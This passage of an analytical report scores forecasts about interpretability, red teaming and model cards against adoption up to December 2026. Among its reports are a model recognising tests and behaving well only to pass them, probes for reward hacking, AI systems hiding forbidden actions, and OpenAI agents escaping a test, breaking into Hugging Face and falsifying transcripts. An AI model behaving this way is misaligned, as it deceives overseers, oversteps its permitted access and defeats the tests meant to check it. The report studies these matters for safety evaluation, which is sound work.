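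The goal would be hard to score even with a clear date, because nobody can count a model's undiscovered problems. Researchers can instead plant faults in a model and count how many an auditor detects. Amodei described such an exercise, in which one team gave a model a fault and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, some of them with help from interpretability. This is encouraging, but the successful teams also had other methods. A team that found 30 of 50 planted faults would have detected "most" of them, but few engineers would call that reliable. Faults that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones.

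Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (between April 2030 and April 2035), interpretability would become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems" in even very advanced AI. It is too early to score this forecast. "Bet strongly" could mean 75% or 95%. The bet was also conditional, since Amodei was describing the field "on its current trajectory", and two of the leading teams have since changed direction. A defender could say that this cancels the bet, while a critic could reply that the outcome was what mattered and that a forecast should allow for researchers changing their minds.

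Amodei predicted that performing and formalising such scans would likely be a key part of how "we" test and deploy the most capable models. This is the only one of the three claims that predicts uptake. It has no date, and "we" could mean Anthropic or the whole industry. He meant a broad scan with a high chance of finding many kinds of fault, and no company has one. Anthropic does use interpretability in tests before release, so a generous reader could already call the forecast correct for one company.

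Amodei had reasons to sound confident, since he used the same essay to recruit for Anthropic's interpretability team, urge rival companies to spend more on the field, and argue that limits on chip exports to China would give it more time. But he also warned that interpretability might not advance quickly enough. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least two years before the earliest date he gave for the scanner.

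### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

In March 2025, a month before the essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published discouraging results from a test of sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judged the method by how accurately it rebuilt activations with few features. Smith and colleagues instead tested whether it helped with a task that people outside the field cared about, detecting harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

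They compared it with a linear probe, about the simplest detector that uses a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from messages already labelled harmful or harmless and uses them to find a weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total is high enough. The other detectors did the same with only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

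Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. The test set included jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data, and harmless messages that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters. The researchers expected the feature-based detectors to do better on this set. They assumed that harmful intent was made up of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a detector limited to a few features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

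The researchers' prediction was wrong. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new examples, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that every harmful message ranks above every harmless one. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap. A probe trained on activations rebuilt by the autoencoders also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new examples than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoders' output was missing some of the useful information.

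The autoencoders were useful in one way. They showed that only the harmless training messages contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed this before the main comparison, and the fix probably made the linear probe look better.

This result covered one task and one model, and Smith and colleagues said it alone would not have made them change course. But other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting bad data. Max Tegmark, whose plan for provably safe AI relied on interpretability, was a co-author. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked for a strong alternative.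 They had "really wanted" the autoencoders to win. An advocate who stops at the first promising result will make overly optimistic forecasts without being dishonest.

Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. They were also surprised by how well linear probes worked and expected them to have many practical uses in monitoring the most advanced models with little compute, a prediction that has held up well.

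### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models using tools on long tasks, and the errors in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. The team would now pick problems that mattered for safety, try the simplest method first, and judge its work by whether it solved a concrete task.

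Their leading example came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and the work did not require a full account of how the model worked.

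Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had been one of the field's best-known advocates. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. By then, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

Other researchers disagreed about what to conclude. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who had left interpretability out of the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed it partly on too much deference to Olah. The critic deserves some credit for being publicly sceptical early on, but leaving a subject off a list can't be scored as a forecast. Another commenter worried instead that a field that only pursues work with a visible payoff within ten years may miss the most important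 discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. If so, funders should not expect useful forecasts of uptake for basic research. A third commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team had focused mainly on a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

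Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand. Developers monitor models largely by reading their output and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic considers its methods for monitoring activations too unreliable to be the main safeguard, though they can catch problems that other methods miss. This is further evidence that Anthropic is well short of its 2027 goal.

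The change of direction does not necessarily make Amodei's goal of detecting most problems harder to reach. DeepMind argues that researchers can do this without understanding the whole model.

### Who uses interpretability

Anthropic has published the most detailed examples of interpretability in audits, partly in its system cards. Besides the work on Sonnet 4.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although nothing in its text showed this. They checked these findings with independent methods. Lindsey's team has also helped investigate real cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. The methods' inventors were closely involved in most of these cases, so this is level 1 at best.

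Linear probes have spread further, reaching level 2. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, followed by a reviewing model, automated investigators and human staff. At Google DeepMind, János Kramár and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) that their research had informed probes that look for misuse in the public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar misuse filter in which Anthropic researchers used probes.

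Probes are appealing mostly because they are cheaper. A company has to pay for a second model to read every conversation, whereas a probe does a little arithmetic on numbers the first model has already produced. A probe can therefore check every conversation and flag the few suspicious ones for closer review. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting a loophole in how its work is graded. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in good results.

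A probe is much narrower in scope than Amodei's MRI scanner, though, because somebody must decide what to look for and supply labelled examples. A probe for requests about biological weapons will not detect that a model has learned to flatter its users. Probes also reveal little about how a model works.

Interpretability played no visible part in the investigation of the most serious incident so far. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. Reading the agents' activations might help in exactly this situation. Yet James Henry (2026) reports in *Unread,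 Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51 pages. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody appears to have tried interpretability methods, though they may have been too immature to help.

There is less evidence of use outside AI companies. Banks have a motive to use interpretability because the law requires lenders to explain some decisions. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, but the fact that they developed it doesn't show that the bank relies on it.

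No company has publicly reported blocking or delaying a release because of an interpretability result. The work on Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to affecting a decision, because it showed that Anthropic's usual tests were giving a false reading. The company still released the model. Its staff may well have found 8% on deliberately difficult tests acceptable, but the release makes it hard to tell whether any result would have stopped them. The case for calling interpretability tests a "key part" of deployment would be much stronger if a developer had said in advance which result would prevent a release.

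### Scoring the claims

The table uses the same scale as the one for formal verification, with levels as of December 2026.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Deadline | Level reached | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2021: reverse-engineering could help explain and anticipate safety problems | Conditional | None | 0 for full reverse-engineering | None |
| Anthropic's team, 2023: the next main obstacle is engineering | Judgement of feasibility | None | Looks too optimistic for sparse autoencoders | Useful for exploration, not a full account of a model |
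| Amodei, 2025: reliably detect most model problems | Goal | Start or end of 2027 | Not met so far | Methods find some problems |
| Amodei, 2025: a dependable "MRI for AI" | Forecast of feasibility | 2030 to 2035 | Too early to score | None yet |
| Amodei, 2025: such scans will be a key part of testing and deployment | Forecast | None | 1 for interpretability in audits, 0 for a broad scan | Partial |
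| Smith and colleagues, 2025: sparse autoencoders are unlikely to transform the field soon | Forecast | None ("any time soon") | Right so far | Still in use as one tool among several |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025: linear probes have many practical uses in monitoring | Forecast of feasibility | None ("today") | 2 | Used largely as described |

Whether the advocates were right depends mainly on what counts as the same technique. The Google DeepMind team concluded that its new approach was not really mechanistic interpretability. On that view, the original programme has fallen short. Its main tool performed worse than a simpler one, full reverse-engineering is still far off, and researchers were already using the most widely adopted method before sparse autoencoders became popular.

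On the more favourable reading, companies did start to look inside their models for safety reasons, as advocates had hoped, within about five years of the first work on language models. Researchers who had spent years on reverse-engineering also knew how to work with activations when a test suddenly stopped working. Google DeepMind now considers those skills one of its team's main advantages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still lists sparse autoencoders among the team's valuable tools.

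Both readings are partly right, but they have different implications for a funder. A foundation that backed sparse autoencoders in 2023 because it expected them to become standard would have picked the wrong technique. It would have done better to pay for training people in the field, even for the same reason. The new approach also has a drawback. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that requiring researchers to beat simple methods on practical tasks favors work that scores well, which may not be the work that produces understanding. For instance, natural language autoencoders can generate plausible descriptions of thoughts that the model never had.

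The original programme may also recover. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the image model that did most to establish the idea, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, make at least 99% of them easy to interpret, and that people can now understand most neurons in much larger models. OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in this research.

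Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it is correct, sparse autoencoders may have failed because they were built to separate features that were never mixed together, and funders could learn little from their failure about reverse-engineering in general. Researchers could check this by repeating the harmful-intent test with individual neurons and seeing whether they perform as well as a linear probe does on new jailbreaks.

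## Red teaming: predictions and what happened

Red teaming has spread further in AI than formal verification or interpretability, but three early papers that promoted it contain no prediction that it would.

### What the advocates wrote

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to US military exercises of the 1960s, which were used to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and their red teams imitate attackers to find weaknesses in an organisation's systems.

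In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed red teaming as one way for AI developers to back up their claims about safety. They recommended that "organizations developing AI should run red teaming exercises" and share their tools and best practices. They also observed that a growing number of company laboratories already had red teams, though best practices were "generally in their early stages". They added that knowing a laboratory had a red team could make its claims more credible, to the extent that effective methods existed and the laboratory demonstrably used them.

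Two years later, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind tried to make testing cheaper. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), they had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot while another program flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. They called the method "one promising tool (among many needed)" and a complement to manual testing. They gave companies' red teams advice on using it but didn't predict how many would adopt it.

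For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 people to try to provoke models into saying harmful things, and published all 38,961 attempts. Against these testers, a model that had been shown examples of harmless conversation did no better than an ordinary one, although earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts had suggested that the examples made it much safer.

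Ganguli and colleagues hoped that publishing their methods would help researchers develop "shared norms, practices, and technical standards", but they gave no date. They came closest to a forecast on secrecy. They wrote that most organisations that did red teaming had "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", and they expected the problem to get worse as more capable models produced more worrying results.

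### How red teaming spread

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

Governments took up red teaming just as quickly. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that staff and outsiders would red-team their models. Eight more companies made the same promise in September. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report red-teaming results to the government.

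The order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Brundage and colleagues had earlier described red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. The drafters may have borrowed the phrase from them, or both may have taken it from computer security. If the drafters borrowed it, the 2020 recommendation influenced policy more than most forecasts do.

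President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then companies had their own reasons to continue red teaming. That month, Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) called it "a central practice" for assessing the safety and security of such products.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and it gives red teaming as an example. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply and calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. This is level 3 uptake for the most capable models sold in the EU.

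In the United States, the focus in 2026 has been on outside testing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it presented as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to require audits by such evaluators.

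### What companies did in practice

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises and 104 research papers to find out what people meant by "red teaming". One exercise took place at DEF CON, and the others tested models from Anthropic (twice), DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four leading developers had therefore used red teaming by the start of 2024, which is about level 2.

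The exercises had little else in common. Some covered one type of danger, such as risks to national security, while others covered anything "harmful". The testers were experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or language models. Paid workers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while in two other cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. Testers short of time tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested.

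Of the 104 research papers, 69 covered only risks that people disagree about, such as what counts as hate speech. Just 19 covered only harms that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private information.

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what a company should disclose. The number of exercises that qualify falls quickly as the criterion gets stricter:

| Criterion | Exercises that met it |
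|---|---|
| Testers found harmful or risky behaviour | 6 of 6 |
| Organisers published examples of it | 3 of 6 |
| Organisers published the full set of attacks | 1 of 6 |
| Developers decided not to release the model | 0 of 6 |

The only full dataset was the Anthropic one that Ganguli and colleagues released. No exercise reported its complete costs. Developers often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had solved the problems.

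Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater". The zero in the last row supports this less than it seems to, because red teaming is meant to find faults so that developers can fix them, and a developer who fixes them has less reason to cancel a release. In all six cases, testers also found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The lack of information about fixes is a more serious problem, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether the exercise worked.

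Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching for reports and news stories, so they may have missed good work that companies kept private. They may also have missed companies that did no red teaming, since those had nothing to announce.

### Outside evaluators

A company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has conflicting interests. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to stop the release. Feffer and colleagues pointed out both problems in 2024, and they have become more important as developers rely more on outside evaluators. Besides red teaming, some of these evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, or investigate incidents, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in.

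One problem with external testing is its timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. The point about timing is correct, although Apollo Research has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator and would benefit from the change it recommends.

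Evaluators may also be unable to measure the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. Even an evaluator with complete access to a company might therefore not know whether its model is safe.

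Even judging whether an attack succeeded is difficult. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to read 1,000 of their red-team conversations and rate how far each tester had succeeded in getting the model to say something bad. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between testers and reviewers was 0.32 for five-point ratings and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If two people would agree on half of the conversations by chance, a score of 0.49 means they agreed on about three quarters. Two competent red teams could therefore report quite different success rates for the same model.

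Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping staff and funding from foundations with links to the industry in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The chief executive of Guidelight, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

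*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's standard for independence has large gaps. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who dismisses warnings of human extinction as "crank claims". The standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The standard also can't remove the worry that a harsh evaluator won't get access next time. Ties like these don't show that any particular evaluation was wrong, and METR published unflattering findings about OpenAI's agents in August. But the gaps matter even if every current evaluator is honest, because governments may soon rely on this standard or a similar one.

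Developers have replied mainly by offering more access. Dario Amodei proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" so they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) considers OpenAI's four assessors credible and welcomes the agreements with them, but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

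More access would largely solve the problem Apollo Research describes. It would do much less to address the immature science or the conflicts of interest, and it wouldn't give evaluators any power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" without other measures, such as a duty to fix the faults that evaluators find.

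### Why it spread faster than formal verification

Red teaming needed no scientific breakthrough. Anyone who could type could test a chatbot, and people in computer security already did similar work. Testers also didn't need anyone to write a specification first, which is the step that delays proofs about general-purpose chatbots. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the testers decide what counted.

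Red teaming was also cheap to start. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on testers, and at least $600,000 in total including engineers and computing. By comparison, the seL4 proof took 20 person-years, which would cost $3 million at $150,000 a year. A company can also begin on a far smaller scale than Anthropic did.

Red teaming also fits existing release schedules. A company with three weeks before a launch can red-team for three weeks and fix some of what it finds, while three weeks of work on a proof that needs three years is worth very little. Developers also suffer some of the harm when they skip testing. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist messages to more than 50,000 followers.

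The remaining reason is that the term "red teaming" is loosely defined. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured way to red-team, describes it as an "umbrella term for any method that adversarially probes a system". That definition covers both an afternoon of employees trying to upset a chatbot and six months of work by biological weapons specialists. A company can therefore promise to do red teaming without committing to much, which probably made the 2023 promises easier to obtain.

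This looseness explains part of the gap between the two techniques. If "formal methods" included every bug-finding tool that borrows ideas from verification, they would also be at level 2 across much of the software industry. People usually judge formal verification by whether it produced a full proof, which is a much stricter test than whether somebody attacked a chatbot before its release.

The loose definition of red teaming makes uptake look more uniform and thorough than it is, but real uptake is still substantial. Two of the six exercises would still qualify under a narrower definition, such as several months of testing before release, and both involved leading developers.

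### Scoring the claims

Levels are as of December 2026.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Deadline | Level reached | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020: developers should run red-teaming exercises | Recommendation | None | 3 in the EU for the most capable models, about 2 elsewhere | From under an hour per tester to several months |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020: developers should share best practices and tools | Recommendation | None | 1 or 2 | Partial, with no common standard for disclosure in 2024 |
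| Perez and colleagues, 2022: language models are a promising tool for red teaming | Judgement of usefulness | None | At least 1 | Used alongside human testers, as they advised |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022: shared norms and technical standards | Goal | None | Not met; companies were discussing a standards body in 2026 | Partial |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022: the problem of secrecy will get worse | Forecast | None | Not about uptake; unclear so far | Does not apply |

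The table's only forecast is about secrecy, and the evidence on it is mixed. Companies withheld findings they considered too sensitive, but some now offer outsiders more access than anyone had in 2022.

These papers therefore contained no confident prediction of uptake for a funder to rely on, although red teaming was adopted more widely than other techniques whose advocates made bold claims. Brundage and colleagues did report that red teaming was already routine in computer security and that AI laboratories had begun to copy it. This was a more useful clue, and a forecaster could have used it in 2020 without knowing that ChatGPT was coming.

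Red teaming was only one of ten recommendations in the report by Brundage and colleagues. The others included bounties for people who find bias or safety problems, and a detailed measurement of the computing power used in a single project. Red teaming may have spread the most, so assessing how well they picked techniques that would spread requires scoring all ten.

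## Model cards and datasheets: counting what was published

Model cards and datasheets are easier to study than red teaming, which outsiders learn about mainly from what companies choose to report, because they are themselves documents and usually public. Researchers have counted tens of thousands of them, and some have read them to see what the writers left out.

### What the authors proposed

Several groups of researchers had similar ideas in 2018. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed "that every dataset be accompanied with a datasheet". They took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its behavior and test results. A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. In the datasheet, its creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it,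 what others should use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, made a narrower proposal for text and speech datasets. A data statement describes whose language the dataset contains and who labelled it. They imagined a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American system for spotting disease outbreaks from Twitter posts. One of its components was trained to recognise English using edited American and British text, so it discards most local posts as "not English". A data statement would have let the staff notice the mismatch before relying on the system.

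Mitchell and colleagues wanted a similar document for the model itself. They suggested nine sections, to fit on one or two pages:

- Model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- Intended use, including uses for which the model is unsuitable
- Factors that may affect performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
- Metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
- Evaluation data
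- Training data
- Quantitative analyses, which give results for each factor and for combinations such as age and gender
- Ethical considerations
- Caveats and recommendations

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* says "We hope this work encourages" developers to publish similarly detailed results with their models. It also suggests that developers might have an incentive to do so, because a card helps people find the right model. Neither statement estimates how many developers would publish such results.

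The most precise dates in this literature appear in fictional scenarios by Bender and Friedman. One begins, "It's 2022 and 'Data Statement' has become an expected section heading". In another, a professional association proposes in 2026 to make data statements compulsory and adopts a standard in 2028. Papers from under-represented regions then decline, partly because editors reject those with inadequate statements. Bender and Friedman said that the scenarios "are not predictive", so scoring them as failed forecasts would misread the paper.

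The 2020 version of the datasheets paper contains a forecast about what adoption would depend on. Gebru and colleagues reported that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to try out datasheets internally. They concluded from this experience that dataset creators would probably write datasheets only if the task became part of their existing workflow. Later counts provide a good test of this forecast.

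### How many models and datasets have a card

Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models that anyone can download. Each model can have a card on its page. The inventors of model cards helped to spread them. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) announced software for producing cards and credited Mitchell and Gebru. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which gives developers a card template. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) describes cards as the default document there and reports that Google and Salesforce also use them for public models.

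Early uptake was modest. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reported that few developers followed the proposal and that those who did often produced poor documentation. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected every card on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022 and discarded the empty ones, which left cards for 39.62% of 55,280 models and 28.48% of 6,758 datasets.

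Liang, Rajani and colleagues did a similar count for 1 October 2022 in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models. They report this as 44.2%, but their counts give 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a site hosts ten popular models with 9,000 downloads each and 90 obscure ones with 100 each. Nine of the popular models and 31 of the obscure ones have cards, so uptake is 40% when counted by repository (the online folder that holds one model). The models with cards account for 84,100 of the 99,000 downloads, so uptake is 85% when counted by download. The popular models largely determine the second figure because they account for ten-elevenths of the downloads.

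The data that Liang and colleagues collected also give a third measure of adoption, the share of publishers who wrote cards. The cards came from 6,392 of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded models, or 31%. Advocates and sceptics could therefore both cite the data, since 91% of downloads were of models with cards but more than two thirds of publishers had never written one.

The share of accounts is the best guide to whether publishers have adopted model cards, though it counts a student's abandoned homework and a large company's work equally. The share of downloads is closer to what a typical user encounters, but one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times without anybody opening the card.

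The count also depends on how a card is defined. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% had a card with any text. The 7,433 datasets whose cards had text received 95.0% of the downloads.

Uptake has grown since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67.04% of nearly two million models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

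| Count | Date | Population | Share with a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 55,280 models | 39.6%, leaving out empty cards |
| Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 6,758 datasets | 28.5%, leaving out empty cards |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 models | 42.8% of models, 90.5% of downloads |
| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | 30.9% of datasets, 95.0% of downloads, leaving out empty cards |
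| *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* | 2025 | Nearly 2 million models | 67.0% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | 99.6% |

The rise from about 40% to 67% in three years is probably real, because all three counts covered the whole site. The last row can't be part of that trend because it covers popular models, which were already much better documented in 2022.

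### What the cards leave out

Liang and colleagues used a program to search each card for words associated with particular sections. They compared all the cards with those of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they made a model than how well it worked or where it failed. The test results they did give were usually averages over a whole test set, so developers rarely provided the breakdown by age, gender and other factors that was central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal.

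Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards instead of relying on keywords. Of these, 93.7% included basic details of the model and 52.4% had a section on intended use, although many of the intended-use sections were blank. One card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

Gebru and colleagues had run into this problem before model cards existed. Their first draft of the datasheet put the legal and ethical questions in one section, which product teams at two large technology companies tended to skip. Gebru and colleagues then deleted the section and spread its questions among the others. The model card kept a separate ethics section, and nearly all developers on Hugging Face left it out. Some may have discussed ethics under another heading, such as limitations, so the share who discussed it is probably higher than 0.3%.

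Effort explains part of the pattern. A developer can copy training settings from a file, but has to run new tests to find out how a model performs for different groups. Hugging Face's user study, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that people had the most trouble writing the sections on limitations and uses.

Of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that model-building software had apparently inserted automatically. This supports the forecast that people would write documentation only if it fitted into their work. But it also undermines one purpose of the technique. Gebru and colleagues said that filling in a datasheet should not be automatic, because they wanted the questions to make people think about their data and perhaps change how they collected it. Developers who never see the questions don't get that benefit, though the automatic text may still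 be enough for readers who want to know a model's carbon emissions.

The more recent counts are mixed. Chae and colleagues found at least some safety information in the cards of 75.2% of the top 500 models. They also searched for keywords and found words related to harmful bias in 183 of the 500 cards, or 37%. A keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a warning that a model "may generate harmful content". They report that such general disclaimers are common and that developers often don't explain how they tested the model.

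Chae and colleagues found no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation, whereas the earlier studies found that popular models and datasets had fuller cards. These results are compatible because Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with one another, while the earlier studies compared popular models with everything on the site. Within the top 500, the developer mattered more than downloads. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety-related words, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

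Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automated tool to extract a structured list of facts from the web pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool found limitations listed for 16.74% of the models and an assessment of safety risks for 9.76%. Nearly every model had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) were more than a placeholder, so counting filled fields would greatly overstate how many models were described.

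The tool also misses information that is there. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which can't be right, because half the cards in the earlier hand-read sample had a section for it. Its figures show what a computer could extract rather than what developers wrote, so it is risky to compare its 16.74% for limitations with the 17.4% from 2022 and conclude that nothing has changed.

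Small samples can show much higher coverage. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Fewer than half covered several other important subjects. For evaluation, the difference between over 90% here and 15.4% in 2022 is probably due more to the choice of cards and the definition of "covered" than to progress.

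### The largest developers

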